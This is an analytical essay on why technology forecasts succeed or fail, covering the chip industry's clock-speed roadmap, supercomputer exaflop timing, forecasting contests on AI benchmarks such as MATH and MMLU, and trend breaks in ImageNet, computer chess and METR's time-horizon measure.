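In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by the same factor, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. This is called Dennard scaling. For example, if lengths and voltage fall to 0.7 of their old values, capacitance also falls to 0.7, the transistor can switch about 1.43 times as fast, and its power and area both fall by about half. Moore had already noted in 1965 that smaller dimensions allow a circuit to run faster at the same power per unit area.

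The result depends on the voltage. The next table gives the change over one generation if all lengths shrink to 0.7 times their previous size and the clock speeds up by a factor of 1.43.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage falls to 0.85 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per transistor | × 0.49 | × 0.72 | × 1.00 |
| Area per transistor | × 0.49 | × 0.49 | × 0.49 |
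| Heat per unit area | × 1.0 | × 1.5 | × 2.0 |

The middle column corresponds to Kahng's 2002 report that designers had been lowering the voltage to 0.85 times its previous value each generation, instead of 0.7, to gain speed. They were also doubling the clock speed each generation, which raises the heat per unit area further, to about 2.1 times that of the previous generation. After a few generations, a fan and a metal heat sink can no longer remove all the heat.

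Designers could not restore the balance by lowering the supply voltage faster. A transistor switches on at its threshold voltage, and it needs a low threshold to stay fast at a low supply voltage. But some current leaks through even when it is off, and at room temperature this leakage rises tenfold for roughly every 60 to 100 millivolts the threshold falls. The thermal energy of electrons sets the 60-millivolt minimum, so shrinking the transistor does not lower it.

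The device forecasts in Kahng's slides showed the supply voltage of fast processors falling from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016, the threshold voltage falling from 0.19 volts to 0.003, and leakage rising a thousandfold. In practice, supply voltages levelled off at around one volt for processors at full speed, and clock speeds had to stop rising to keep the heat manageable. Designers used the extra transistors for more cores and larger memories.

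### Could anyone have labelled the break in advance?

The people making the forecast could see the danger. Kahng told a summer school in June 2002 that clock speeds could no longer double with each generation.

Power was one obstacle to further increases in clock speed. The other was that half of the past speed-up had come from doing less work in each clock cycle, which has a limit. Designers measure the length of a cycle in delays through a simple gate, and Kahng put the practical minimum for a processor core at 14 to 16 such delays. Below that, too much of each cycle is spent passing results from one stage to the next.

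The committee had already reduced its forecast for these reasons. It expected clock speed to double every three years until 2010 and every five years after that, instead of every two years. Kahng's slides include a more pessimistic scenario, "without innovation", in which clock speed doubled every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Starting from 1.7 GHz in 2001, it would have reached about 12 GHz in 2016, still more than twice the actual figure.

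Most of the error came from assuming that faster transistors would make faster processors. The device forecasts implied that transistors would be about ten times as fast in 2016 as in 2001. Holding the work per cycle constant would therefore have lowered the 2016 clock forecast from 29 to about 17 GHz and shrunk the log error from −1.75 to about −1.2.

The people who knew most about the problem still underestimated it after the break. The 2007 edition started from 4.7 GHz and assumed that speed would rise by a factor of at most 1.25 per generation, because processor power had levelled off at about 120 watts. This put the maximum at about 9 GHz in 2016, three generations later. The nine-year error was up to −0.61, compared with −0.79 for the nine-year forecast made in 2001.

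A judge labelling forecasts in 2001 would have found "red bricks", the roadmap's term for requirements with no known solution, for both half-pitch and clock speed. The rule suggested earlier calls a trend steady if it has ten years of data and needs no undemonstrated method. It would have wrongly labelled half-pitch after 2007 as break-prone, because further progress seemed to need a new kind of lithography. The faster transistors also needed new materials, so clock speed could have received either label, and the rule might have failed to label it break-prone.

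A label based on the kind of obstacle would have been better. Lithographers had several candidate replacements, and the atomic limit was still far away. The voltage problem came from the physics of the transistor everyone was using, and no replacement was ready. An engineer in 2001 could have made that distinction, but it is much easier to make now, and many predicted physical limits in lithography had turned out to be wrong. The red bricks could be used to test the idea without hindsight, by comparing the errors of forecasts marked red when they were made with the errors of those that were not, across all the quantities in the old tables.

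The 1999 edition forecast one speed for the "local" clock, which runs small parts of a chip, and another for signals that travel across the whole chip. For 2014, the local forecast was 13.5 GHz and the across-chip forecast was 3.6 GHz. Intel's fastest mainstream desktop processor that year had a base speed of 4.0 GHz, so the log errors are −1.22 and 0.11. The across-chip forecast was accurate by accident. It was low because long wires are slow, which is a different problem from heat, and the across-chip forecast for 2005 had been much too low, at 2.0 GHz against an actual 3.8 GHz.

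The 1999 committee's short-run forecast for the local clock was too cautious as well. Chip makers were reaching 2.1 GHz in 2001, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001), a year earlier than the 1999 table had forecast. Three years before clock speeds stalled, the most recent forecast errors therefore wrongly suggested that later speeds would also exceed the forecasts.

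### The first exaflop computer

Supercomputers kept improving after processor clock speeds stalled, because their builders could add more processors. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest machines twice a year since 1993 by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations. The leading machine passed one petaflop (10¹⁵ operations a second) in June 2008, eleven years after an earlier machine passed a thousandth of that speed. Around 2010, many in the field expected an exaflop, a thousand petaflops, in 2018 or 2019. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine on the list to reach an exaflop, in June 2022.

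A hindcast shows how slowly the error became apparent. For each starting year, it takes the speed of the fastest machine on the June list and assumes that the top speed will keep growing at its average rate over the previous ten years.

| Origin (June) | Yearly growth in log speed | Forecast date for one exaflop | Actual minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.66 | Late 2018 | 3.6 years |
| 2010 | 0.66 | Early 2020 | 2.4 years |
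| 2012 | 0.61 | Early 2019 | 3.3 years |
| 2014 | 0.69 | Mid-2019 | 3.1 years |
| 2016 | 0.58 | Mid-2020 | 1.9 years |
| 2018 | 0.48 | Late 2022 | −0.4 years |

Between 2008 and 2014 the horizon fell from fourteen years to eight, but the timing error stayed at about three years. A slope change produces this kind of plateau in forecasts of a single target. The error shrank only after the ten-year average included several years of slower growth. From June 2013 to June 2022, the top speed grew by only 0.39 a year.

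The speed of the fastest machine is a poor early indicator of a slowdown because one government project can double the record and then hold it for years. China's Tianhe-2, for example, led the TOP500 list from June 2013 to November 2015. The slowdown appeared earlier in the speed of the slowest machine on the list, which grew in log terms by 0.72 a year from 2003 to 2008, 0.47 from 2008 to 2013 and 0.32 from 2013 to 2022. A forecaster in 2013 could have seen the slowdown there while growth at the top still looked normal.

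Power again explains part of the slowdown. Roadrunner, the first petaflop machine, used about 2.3 megawatts, and Frontier, 14 years later, used 21. Speed rose about 1,070-fold between the two machines but speed per watt rose only about 120-fold, so builders made up the rest by using nine times as much power. Increasing power use further becomes expensive and depends on budgets, which forecasters cannot predict from trends in chips.

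The date when a machine first passed an exaflop is slightly uncertain, because two Chinese machines reportedly did so in 2021 but their operators did not submit results to the list. Counting them would reduce each positive error by about a year, but the plateau would remain.

### Hardware trends since the stall

The fastest desktop processors still run at around 6 GHz, less than twice as fast as in 2004. Some other measures have grown much faster. Nvidia's specifications for two of its AI processors, the V100 (announced in 2017) and the B200 (announced in 2024), give growth rates from almost zero to more than 0.6 a year. Nvidia doesn't publish list prices, so the row for cost assumes that a B200 sells for four times as much as a V100 did.

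| Measure | V100 to B200 | Yearly growth in logarithms | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | × 1.3 | 0.04 | 18 years |
| 16-bit operations per dollar (assumed price) | × 4.5 | 0.22 | 3.1 years |
| Transistors per piece of silicon | × 4.9 | 0.24 | 3.0 years |
| 16-bit operations per watt | × 5.4 | 0.25 | 2.8 years |
| Transistors per package | × 9.9 | 0.34 | 2.1 years |
| 16-bit operations per second | × 18 | 0.43 | 1.6 years |
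| Operations per second in the shortest number format available | × 72 | 0.63 | 1.1 years |

The number of transistors per package has kept doubling every two years, as Moore forecast, only because Nvidia began to join two pieces of silicon. The largest gain comes from counting 4-bit calculations, which the V100's fastest circuits could not do, as equal to 16-bit ones. Calculations with 4-bit numbers are useful for some AI work but not for most scientific simulation. Two products from one company cannot establish an industry trend, but they show that a forecaster has to say which of these measures will keep growing.

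Some sources of growth have foreseeable limits. A number format cannot shrink much below 4 bits, just as Moore's circuits could not improve by saving space once none was wasted, so growth in the last row should slow unless something replaces that contribution. The B200 uses 1,000 watts where the V100 used 300, and each further increase needs better cooling. These limits matter less for the total computing power of a data centre, because its owner can buy more chips. The forecast then depends on money and electricity supply. The TOP500 record has grown slowly since Frontier. In November 2025 the leader, El Capitan in California, ran at 1.8 exaflops, which implies yearly growth of only about 0.14, though many of the largest AI computers never appear on the list.

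### Three hypotheses and one or two breaks

The roadmap is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that accuracy depends only on the horizon. The same committee made both forecasts in the same document, and after fifteen years the log errors were 0.19 for density and −1.75 for clock speed. Using processor density instead of the memory half-pitch narrows the gap, but the log errors still differ by a factor of three.

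The clock speed forecasts contradict the hypothesis that accuracy depends only on the type of change, because the three-year forecast was nearly perfect and the error grew at each longer horizon. The half-pitch forecasts fit the hypothesis better, since their errors stayed small at every horizon. But it helped that the industry was working to a schedule and that a committee happened to foresee the change in slope.

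The gap between the quantities widened from 0.05 at three years to more than 1.5 at fifteen, as the interaction hypothesis predicts. The weakness in this evidence is that calling clock speed "break-prone" is easy in hindsight. The best-informed people at the time expected a slowdown but misjudged its size by a wide margin, and the label would not have helped anyone planning for 2004.

The five clock-speed errors in the roadmap comparison all come from one break in the trend. Without that break, there would be no evidence that accuracy differs between types of change. The later-than-forecast arrival of exaflop computing adds a second slope change, but limits on power contributed to both, so the two cases are not fully independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 1.3 independent cases. The slowdown of the late 1970s had a different cause, and Moore forecast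 it, which is evidence that an expert can sometimes foresee a break.

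## Forecasts of machine-learning benchmarks by people

People forecasting progress in machine learning often have to predict scores on a benchmark that is only months old, whereas the chip industry's forecasters had decades of measurements to work from. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and its record is the best score anyone has reported. Since 2021, organisers of several contests have asked people to predict these records for set dates, so the forecasts are precise enough to score for accuracy.

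### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Of the four benchmarks, MATH contains competition problems for secondary-school students, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from school to professional level. The other two are Adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system can still recognise images altered to fool it, and Something Something v2, which tests whether it can recognise actions in short videos.

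| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |

The same group made all four forecasts about ten and a half months ahead, so the horizon cannot explain why the MATH forecast was so much worse than the video forecast. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the group's 90 percent intervals. If the intervals had been accurate and the benchmarks independent, there would have been about a 5 percent chance of two or more misses out of four.

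The Hypermind forecasts may have missed because forecasters put in little effort, as the average payout was about $20 a question, or because the interface limited how wide a distribution could be. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to forecast MATH performance in 2026 without that limit. Samotsvety gave a roughly three in four chance that the highest score would still be below 50.3 percent. Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly high.

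The MATH result also depended on the question's closing date. Google published the score of Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high.

For the next round, Steinhardt (2022) made his own forecasts after an hour's discussion with his research group. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, he listed possible improvements to Minerva and guessed how many points each might add, such as 8 for a better way of combining many attempts at a problem and 5 for more training on mathematics. He also estimated the chance that nobody would make significant progress on MATH. Major language-model papers had appeared at a rate of about 1.7 a year, and if they arrive at random, the chance of a year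 without one is e^(−1.7), or 18 percent. He lowered this to 12 percent to allow for papers specifically about mathematics.

His median for MATH in June 2023 was 73 percent, with an 80 percent interval from 55 to 90. The table compares his medians with those on Hypermind in July 2022.

| Benchmark | Hypermind | Steinhardt | Result, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% |

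Metaculus forecasters gave a median forecast of 74 percent for MATH and expected about the same MMLU score as Steinhardt did. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked Metaculus and himself first and Hypermind last. He acknowledged that he had both made forecasts and was the judge of any ambiguous result, but the two results were clear enough that this mattered little.

More time did not improve the Metaculus forecast for MATH. The final median forecast for the MATH record was 76.3 percent, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 70.7 to 79.5 percent. The result was below that range, so Metaculus forecasters had overestimated progress, while Hypermind's July median had again been too low.

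MATH and MMLU no longer distinguish the best systems from one another. Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021), which had 76 forecasters, resolved at a record score of 94.8 percent. MMLU scores are also close to their ceiling, and developers have moved on to harder tests such as FrontierMath.

### Why percentage scores mislead

If a system's ability improves steadily, its percentage score tends to follow an S-curve, like the share of factories using a new process. A simple model is

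score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

Rearranging it gives the log-odds of the score:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = ability − difficulty

Suppose a system's ability rises by 1 each year and its score starts at 1 percent. In the following years it scores about 3, 7, 17, 36, 60 and 80 percent. Someone who extended the first three scores in a straight line would later think progress had suddenly accelerated, although ability rose at the same rate throughout.

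The model also shows why the size of a miss depends on the forecast value. On MATH, the log-odds were −1.93 for the forecast and 0.01 for the result, a difference of 1.94. The next table applies the same difference to other forecasts.

| Forecast | Result if the log-odds are 1.94 higher | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 8.4% | 7 |
| 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 |
| 50% | 87.4% | 37 |
| 90% | 98.4% | 8 |

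If a group forecast 1.3 percent on a harder test and the result was 8.4 percent, the forecast would probably look only slightly wrong, but its error in estimating ability would be as large as the one that made the MATH forecast famous.

The benchmark with the larger forecast error can also change from one year to the next. Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was 10 points too low in 2022 and 14 points too low in 2023. In log-odds, the error doubled from 0.44 to 0.88, because points near the top of the scale are harder to gain and count for more. On MATH, Hypermind's log-odds error fell from 1.94 to 0.25 at almost the same horizon, possibly because forecasters in 2022 already knew about Minerva's methods.

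The original contest also tests the effect of the horizon directly, because the forecasters predicted MATH scores for several dates at once. For the last date, June 2025, the best available figure is the 94.8 percent reached before the end of 2024, so the calculated error is a minimum.

| Date | Forecast from August 2021 | Result | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
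| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 | 1.94 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 49 | 2.15 |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% | At least 43 | At least 2.82 |

The four-year forecast seems more accurate than the two-year one when error is measured in percentage points, but in log-odds the error keeps growing slowly with the horizon. Regressing the log of the log-odds error on the log of the horizon gives a slope of about 0.25 between the first and last dates, or about 0.4 if the 2025 record was 97 percent. A single jump soon after the forecast would give a slope of 0, and shocks that accumulate over time would give 0.5. Most of the error was already present after ten months. The forecasters also misjudged the timing by a wide margin, expecting a score of about 50 percent in mid-2025 when models reached it three years earlier.

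The Metaculus forecasts from July 2022 lost more accuracy at longer horizons. They were 0.22 too high in log-odds for June 2023. The median forecast for June 2025 was 88 percent, which was at least 0.91 too low in log-odds.

Log-odds are an imperfect scale for benchmark scores. They do not account for guessing, which should score about 25 percent on MMLU because each question has four possible answers. Measuring only the improvement over guessing raises the 2022 error from 0.44 to 0.56. Log-odds are also undefined for a score of 0 percent, which is a problem on new benchmarks that no system can yet solve.

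Some evidence suggests that the log-odds scale works across different tests. Costa compared six systems that had taken both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options. A gain of 10 points on MMLU corresponded to about 13 on MMLU-Pro, so joining the two series could make progress look faster. A gain of 1 in log-odds on MMLU corresponded to about 0.98 on MMLU-Pro, so the scale removed nearly all of the apparent acceleration. But the 95 percent interval for that figure runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent departure from equal gains would take about 23 systems.

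### The 2022 tournament and a later panel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest between June and October 2022. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 169 participants and 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Some participants were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, who have outstanding records on general forecasting questions.

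The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the results on four AI questions. These covered MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The MATH and MMLU questions were about scores in 2024, roughly two years after the forecasts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, about three years after the forecasts.

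| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. Part of the difference may come from who had read the latest research. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the MATH record would exceed 55 percent in 2024. Steinhardt notes that they had failed to anticipate Minerva, which came out close to the first deadline. Some of the experts may have heard about it in time.

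The Olympiad result is weaker evidence against the forecasts than the percentages suggest. Each year's exam has six problems, usually two easy, two medium and two hard. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the 2025 exam had only one hard problem, which was among the three hardest since 2000. AI systems won gold by solving the other five. On a more typical exam, the same systems might have missed gold, and the forecasts would have looked more accurate.

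Participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their forecasts for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air were even less accurate. The median forecast for the amount captured in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the machines captured about 0.01 million.

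The AI and carbon removal forecasts are nearly a matched comparison, because they came from the same tournament and had similar horizons. The carbon removal forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60 after about two years, so AI was not uniquely hard to predict. These overestimates also weaken the idea that people are always too cautious about new technology. The comparison doesn't show that AI went through a break and carbon removal didn't, because both were new fields with short records.

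Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that changed slowly. The median of many forecasts was substantially more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

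The institute later set up a panel of experts that regularly makes forecasts about AI. For 2026, the panel's median forecast was that the best system would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released in December 2025, scored 33 percent. The gap is 19 percentage points, or 1.1 in log-odds. However, LiveCodeBench Pro's problem sets change as new programming contests take place, so the forecast and the score may not refer to the same problems. If GPT-5.2 faced an easier set, part of the gap is due to the easier problems rather than to progress.

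Superforecasters are not always the most cautious group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a later institute report on when AI systems would forecast better than superforecasters. The median forecasts, which can't be scored yet, were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews the writer's own mid-January predictions for the end of the year. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too low. The prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026 also seemed to have failed by then, but on closer inspection the case was ambiguous.

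### Milestones and dates that slipped

Surveys of researchers include forecasts that were too early as well as too late. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, who had estimated the year by which AI was as likely as not to reach each one. The median date for providing phone banking services as well as a human was 2022, but AI had not reached that milestone when the list was graded. It had also not yet translated as well as a fluent amateur, which researchers had expected by 2023, though that year had not ended.

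The author acknowledges that these grades are subjective. Judges could disagree, for example, about whether a bank's AI system counts if it handles most calls well but still passes difficult ones to staff.

Missing milestones also bias the average timing error. Suppose researchers expect three milestones in 2022. AI reaches one in 2019 and another in 2021, and the third is still missing in 2023. An analyst who averages only the completed milestones will report that progress came two years early. Even if the third arrives immediately, the true average is only one year early, and a longer delay could easily make that average late.

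Dates for general AI are harder to score, because nobody knows the outcome. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that forecast dates have moved much closer to the present over several years. Researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. But rewording the question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so some of the apparent change in opinion could come from sampling or from how people interpreted the question.

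Metaculus asks forecasters when "weakly general AI" will arrive, meaning a single system that passes several tests, including one on an old video game. The forecast date moved earlier for years as language models improved, then moved later between 2025 and 2026. Metaculus's question list in July 2026 gave a median of August 2028 from about 1,800 forecasters. Each date that passes without a qualifying system counts against the forecasts that favoured it, but the shift to a later median does not prove that the earlier dates were wrong. A lack of interest in running all the tests on one system could also delay the result, even if AI progress does not slow.

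### Metaculus's record on AI

The famous misses on MATH are a poor sample of AI forecasts. Metaculus has scored all its AI questions that had known outcomes at the time of its review, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 about a number or date. More than 2,000 people had forecast the yes-or-no questions, and about 1,100 the others. Metaculus scored the number and date questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over every possible threshold, so lower is again better.

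| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numbers and dates (ranked score) |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted by past accuracy | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Naive baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline assigns a 50 percent probability to every yes-or-no question. For questions with a range of permitted answers, it gives every value in the range equal probability. Metaculus did this review partly to answer a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance. It calculates that even perfectly calibrated forecasters would score worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the outcomes were uncertain.

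The results for numbers and dates are good evidence that the community had some predictive knowledge. The evidence is less clear for yes-or-no questions, because the baseline there was always saying 50 percent, which is easier to beat than the constant forecast in the proliferation study. If only 30 percent of the events had happened, a constant forecast of 30 percent would have scored 0.21.

Metaculus also included questions about AI funding, laws and company strategy, so good scores on the whole collection do not imply that its benchmark forecasts were good. Metaculus did not report how accuracy changed with the horizon. An earlier analysis by the forecaster Charles Dillon found weak, inconclusive evidence that the community had expected more AI progress than occurred. The large misses on MATH and MMLU may therefore be unusual among AI forecasts, though benchmark forecasts concern capabilities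 more directly than forecasts about laws do.

### A break, a missed trend or a faulty measure?

The case for a break is strongest for MATH in 2022. Minerva was built on PaLM, a Google model from April 2022, and wrote out its reasoning step by step before answering, a technique that came into wide use only with PaLM. It was also trained on web pages with their mathematical notation intact, which earlier developers had often filtered out. Forecasters in August 2021 had no results from these methods combined, and the record rose from about 7 to 50 percent in one day.

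The break looks smaller over a longer period. The log-odds of the MATH record rose by an average of 1.6 a year between March 2021 and September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95 percent. Minerva was only about four months ahead of a straight line between those dates, and the June 2023 record was less than two months behind it. By this reading, progress was roughly steady, but nobody published a strong result for over a year. The Hypermind forecasters had predicted a rise of only about 0.7 a year after 2022.

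Forecasters in 2021 could not have drawn that line, because it relies on scores up to 2024. MATH was new, and its first scores gave no reliable rate of improvement. Even if the trend was steady, failing to extrapolate it was not a mistake like ignoring 30 years of solar prices. A year later, extrapolating from the scores would have given too high a forecast. Steinhardt calculated that continuing the average monthly gain, including Minerva's jump, would take the score to 85.1 percent in June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6 percent. The error came from counting a sudden jump as normal progress, as in the earlier case of a level jump inside the estimation window.

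Forecasters do seem to have missed a trend on MMLU in the second round. The record among models that saw only a few example questions had risen from 43.9 percent in July 2020 to 67.5 percent in March 2022. Continuing at that rate in log-odds gives 81 percent for June 2023. That is too low by 0.39 in log-odds, less than half of Hypermind's error of 0.88. Hypermind's median was also lower than the 74.2 percent that Steinhardt expected from combining the strengths of two already published models.

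Private information may have made that error harder to avoid. In a comment on Steinhardt's 2023 article, a participant in both Hypermind and the institute's tournament wrote that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public. The other forecasters were trying to predict a record that OpenAI had already set privately.

A steady rise in the computing power used for training might explain many benchmark gains, but recent data are too sparse to test this properly. Costa found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release in the audit. Only seven of the audit's 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a result on METR's test of how long a task they can complete. Those seven were not a representative sample, so a smooth line through them could reflect which developers disclosed their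 data.

Faults in how scores are measured explain some of the remaining error. Costa treats a score as depending on the model, the version of the test, the instructions, the computing budget and the marking method. Changing any of the last four can raise the score without a better model. Minerva generated many answers to each problem and chose the most common one, which added almost 17 percentage points. With one answer per problem, it would have scored about 33 percent, and the forecast error would have fallen from 1.94 to about 1.2 in log-odds. Allowing the model many attempts therefore accounts for about a third of the forecast error.

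Rules about tools can matter as much. In August 2023 researchers reported a MATH score of 84.3 percent for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Dan Hendrycks's team had collected its human results without calculators, and one of the MATH questions on Metaculus excluded such tools. The gap between the 84.3 percent score and the official June record was 0.85 in log-odds, almost as large as Hypermind's MMLU error. Forecasting a record therefore requires predicting both how good the models will be and which attempts will qualify.

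Generous rules about which attempts qualify usually raise a benchmark record, because the record is the best qualifying attempt. That could make forecasters look too cautious even if they judged the models correctly. This explanation is less convincing for MMLU in 2023, when GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent with only five example questions in its prompt and no special training for the test.

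## Trend lines for AI capability and their breaks

In 2023 a line through past MMLU scores came closer to the result than Hypermind's forecasters did. Such a line doesn't account for new methods, so its errors can show whether a change of method breaks a trend. Two useful cases are image recognition, where deep neural networks became the dominant method after 2012, and chess, where they matched the strongest programs a few years later. These networks learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

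### Image recognition and chess

ImageNet was an annual contest in which programs labelled photographs. Each program could offer five labels per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the winning error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network from the University of Toronto, lowered it to 16.4 percent. The runner-up, which used older methods, had an error rate of 26.2 percent.

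AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* converts this gain into years of progress at the earlier rate. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in the first year and by 9.4 in the second, when AlexNet won. The second drop equals 3.9 years of progress at the first year's rate, which puts AlexNet about three years ahead of a linear trend. It was four years ahead if the trend is linear in the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is linear in the reciprocal. All three estimates are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

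That test checks for jumps in level and can miss a change in slope. The next table extends the 2010–2011 rate of improvement, measured in logarithms, to later contests. The results for 2015 and 2017 come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Contest | Error rate forecast from 2011 | Winning error rate | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 23.6% | 16.4% | −0.36 |
| 2013 | 21.6% | 11.7% | −0.61 |
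| 2014 | 19.8% | 6.7% | −1.08 |
| 2015 | 18.1% | 3.6% | −1.62 |
| 2017 | 15.1% | 2.3% | −1.91 |

The winning error rate fell by an average of 0.40 a year in logarithms from 2012 to 2017, compared with 0.09 before AlexNet, so the trend forecast's log error kept growing in size. It would have stayed near −0.36 if AlexNet had caused only a one-time drop in the error rate. Most entrants in 2013 had already switched to deep networks. The new method therefore seems to have changed the slope of the trend, even though its first result was only a few years ahead of the old trend.

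The earlier trend is the weak point because it consists of two contests. AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous", and the organisers were still changing the object categories in those years. A forecaster in 2011 could not have called this trend steady, and would have classed it as break-prone under the ten-year rule suggested earlier.

Chess has a much longer record, as the Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since the mid-1980s by playing them against one another. It uses the Elo scale, on which a given rating gap always implies the same expected result, so ratings have no ceiling, unlike test scores, which stop at 100 percent. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the top rating between 1984 and 2018 that exceeded ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress. A much stronger program,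 Rybka 3, and faster computers both contributed to it, having entered the ratings at the same time.

Most of that record predates neural networks in chess, so it provides little evidence about a paradigm shift. The years since provide more. LC0 is a neural-network program that, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself. Adrien (2024) reports that the Swedish ratings put LC0 at 3,582 and Stockfish, a program from the older search-based tradition, at 3,586. With a gap that small, the stronger program should score 50.6 percent against the other. The top rating was still on the straight line that ratings had followed before neural networks.

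A new method entered computer chess without breaking the trend in the best rating, though the two methods have been partly mixed since 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. The trend may have held because the older programs were still improving, so the new ones had to catch up with rising ratings. In ImageNet's 2012 contest, by contrast, the best of the older programs did slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

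### Forecasting METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and security to attempt the tasks, and runs each model on every task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

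In March 2025 Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Suppose a forecaster takes this as 207 days and starts from the 60-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, so the forecast is

60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes

or about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours. The log error is 1.33, and on the old trend a model would have reached 12 hours only in March 2027, thirteen months later than one did.

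The size of the error depends on choices that the forecaster or METR made.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Forecast | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 207 days | 2.7 hours | 1.51 |
| 60 minutes | 207 days | 3.2 hours | 1.33 |
| 60 minutes | 172 days | 4.0 hours | 1.09 |
| 60 minutes | 89 days | 14.8 hours | −0.21 |

The first row uses the horizon of about 50 minutes that Ziegler and colleagues gave for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time. The 60-minute figure comes from a revised set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, so a forecaster in 2025 could not have known it. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the old set. The third row adjusts for the change in tasks, using Costa's estimate that one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. The adjustment removes less than a fifth of the log error.

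The last row is close to the result mostly because of hindsight. METR calculated the 89-day doubling time in January 2026 from models released since 2024, including nearly every model from the forecast period. It corrected a statistical mistake in its horizons about a month later.

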